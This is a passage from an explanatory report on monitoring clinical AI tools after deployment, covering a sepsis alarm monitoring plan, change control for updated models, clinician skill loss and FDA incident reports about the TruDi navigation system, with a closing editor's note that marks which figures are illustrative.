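One remedy is to compare patients just above and just below the alarm threshold. If the alarm sounds at a risk of 20 per cent, patients at 19 and 21 per cent should be much alike apart from the alarm. If 18 per cent of those just below the threshold develop shock and 11 per cent of those just above it do, the alarm probably prevents some cases. Few patients fall so close to the threshold, so a hospital may need years of data or partners at other hospitals. Another remedy is to hide a random share of alarms, but this is acceptable only while doctors are unsure whether the alarm helps.

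### A monitoring plan

Hospitals have little official guidance on what to measure. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, a scoping review, found 39 relevant sources. A third were opinion papers or narrative reviews, and another third were simulation studies. Only one was a guideline, and it contained little about specific measures. The plan below is an example for the septic shock alarm, and its thresholds are not a standard.

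| Measure | Interval | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or impossible inputs | Daily | Over 5% of patients | Withhold predictions until someone fixes the feed |
| Number of alarms | Weekly | Half or one and a half times the usual number | Check the data and the mix of patients |
| Alarms unanswered after 15 minutes | Monthly | Over 20% | Ask staff why and adjust the alarm |
| Shock cases flagged beforehand | Quarterly | Fewer than 20 of 36 | Review every missed case |
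| Predicted and observed shock among unflagged patients | Yearly | More than a third apart | Recalibrate |
| Sensitivity by age, sex and ward | Yearly | 10 points below the average, in groups with at least 50 cases | Investigate, and restrict use if the gap is real |
| Serious harm with a possible link to the tool | At once | One case | Investigate and consider switching the tool off |

Unflagged patients are useful for checking calibration because no alarm prompted staff to treat them. The baseline for the quarterly figure is the alarm's performance in use, so the expected number of cases caught is 24 of 36 rather than 29.

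A lower threshold causes less needless worry but detects a real decline more slowly. If the alarm still catches two thirds of cases, the count will fall below 20 by chance in about 6 per cent of quarters, or roughly once every four years. If the true rate falls to a half, the count will fall below 20 in 69 per cent of quarters. Lowering the threshold to 18 would cut needless worry to about 1 per cent of quarters, but the hospital would notice the real decline in only 43 per cent.

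The hospital should name one person who receives these figures and has the authority to switch the tool off. Each record should include the software version, the output and what the clinician then did. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, a paper on software for prostate biopsies, also recommends recording the scanner and the reason for accepting or rejecting each suggestion. Without these details, the hospital cannot tell whether a rise in errors began with a new scanner, a new software version or a change in how staff use the tool. The hospital must also report serious incidents to the manufacturer and the authorities where the rules require it.

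It is unclear how many hospitals do any of this. According to the blog post *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026), a review of 12 studies of deployed clinical AI found none that reported a formal mechanism for continued oversight by clinicians. The post does not name the review, so readers cannot check the review's methods. The post also claims that oversight ends after launch, but the finding does not show this, because a hospital may supervise a tool without describing it in a paper.

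### Planned updates

A developer can lock a model before release or let it keep learning from new patients. Hatherley and Sparrow (2023), in *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*, describe the dilemma this poses for a regulator. If the regulator approves only the version it has tested, patients miss out on improvements. If it approves a model that keeps changing, it may expose patients to faults that did not exist when the model was approved.

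The FDA's early proposal was that developers should state in advance how a model would change, within what limits, and how they would control the risks. Critics objected that it gave little indication of how anyone would monitor performance and even suggested that manufacturers could do it themselves. The general idea is now known as a predetermined change control plan. For the septic shock alarm, one might say:

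- *Allowed:* refitting the model every six months on the hospital's latest records.
- *Not allowed:* new inputs, new groups of patients, or use by different staff.
- *Tests:* sensitivity within 2 points of the current version on a fixed set of past patients, and no new failures in the response test.
- *Release:* two weeks of silent running beside the old version, which stays available.

The fixed test set should include rare conditions, because retraining can make a model lose what it learned earlier, a fault called catastrophic forgetting. The developer should also compare each new version with the original, because five updates that each lose 2 points would all pass the test above but together lower the score by 10.

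Hatherley and Sparrow add that copies of a model diverge when each hospital retrains its own, as hospitals can with the second version of Epic's sepsis model. The same patient could then receive different scores at two hospitals, and a trial at one would be weaker evidence of how well the model works at the other.

### Loss of skill

Clinicians who use AI every day may become worse at working without it. This matters when the software fails and when a hospital relies on them to catch the tool's mistakes. Agweyu and colleagues raise this concern and cite a 2025 observational study by Budzyń and colleagues of doctors at several centres who use colonoscopy to look for growths in the bowel.

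An observational study of this kind can mislead if the mix of examinations done without AI changes after the AI is introduced. Suppose doctors find growths in 40 per cent of high-risk patients and 20 per cent of low-risk ones. Before AI, half the patients are high-risk, so doctors find growths in 30 per cent of patients. The hospital then uses AI mainly for high-risk patients, so they make up only a quarter of the examinations done without it. The detection rate in those examinations drops to 25 per cent, although the doctors are as skilled as before.

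A stronger test would have doctors work without AI in randomly chosen sessions, and would follow similar doctors who never use it over the same months. Researchers need about 1,250 examinations in each period to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 30 to 25 per cent, so a hospital can rarely measure a single doctor's decline. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of reviews, lists the measurement of lost skill among the open research questions.

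### What incident reports can show

Trials are usually too small to reveal rare injuries, so regulators also collect reports of harm from devices in use. Such reports are hard to interpret, as with those about the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus surgery. In 2021 its seller, Acclarent, announced that the software would use machine learning.

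According to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, the FDA received eight unconfirmed reports about TruDi in the roughly three years before the change, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury. Since then it has received at least 100 unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and adverse events. By November 2025 the reports described injuries to at least 10 people, including a leak of the fluid around the brain, a punctured skull base and two strokes after damage to an artery. Most of them alleged that the system had misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were.

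Both stroke patients have sued, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. One plaintiff claims that Acclarent accepted a goal of only 80 per cent accuracy for some of the new technology. Acclarent denies the allegations. Its current owner, Integra LifeSciences, says there is no credible evidence of a causal link between TruDi or its AI and any injury. Reuters could not verify the claims in the lawsuits, which were still in progress when it published.

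The number of reports per year rose about ninefold, but the rate per operation may not have risen, because surgeons may also have used the device more often and the reports do not include the number of operations. The FDA cautions that the reports often lack detail, that one incident can produce several reports, and that reports alone cannot establish blame. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1436* describes one of the stroke cases but draws on the Reuters investigation, so it is not independent confirmation.

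FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) records a recall that began on 21 September 2023. A recall means a company is correcting or removing a product because of a problem. The recall alone does not show that the problem was connected to the AI or to any patient's injury.

Reports can also exaggerate a fault. Reuters found at least 16 reports that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed them and concluded that its device had missed only one, though the company was judging its own product. When failures are silent, reports probably understate the problem more often than they exaggerate it. If a sepsis alarm fails to sound, staff may never learn that it should have, so nobody files a report.

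A cluster of similar reports is still a good reason to investigate. For TruDi, investigators would need the software version used in each operation, a recording of the screen, scans that show where the instrument really was, and the number of operations before and after the change. They could then compare injury rates and check whether the displayed position was wrong before the surgeon cut.

<!-- Editor's note, not for print: four items in the brief are incomplete. (1) Colonoscopy study: no page gave its results or any replications, so I gave no figures from memory; the numbers in that passage are invented. (2) The review of 12 deployments: the primary paper was not found, so the claim rests on a blog post and is marked as such. (3) Predetermined change plans: the FDA's current guidance was not reached; the example plan is mine. (4) Silent trials, the feedback problem and the monitoring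 thresholds follow general reasoning with invented numbers. -->
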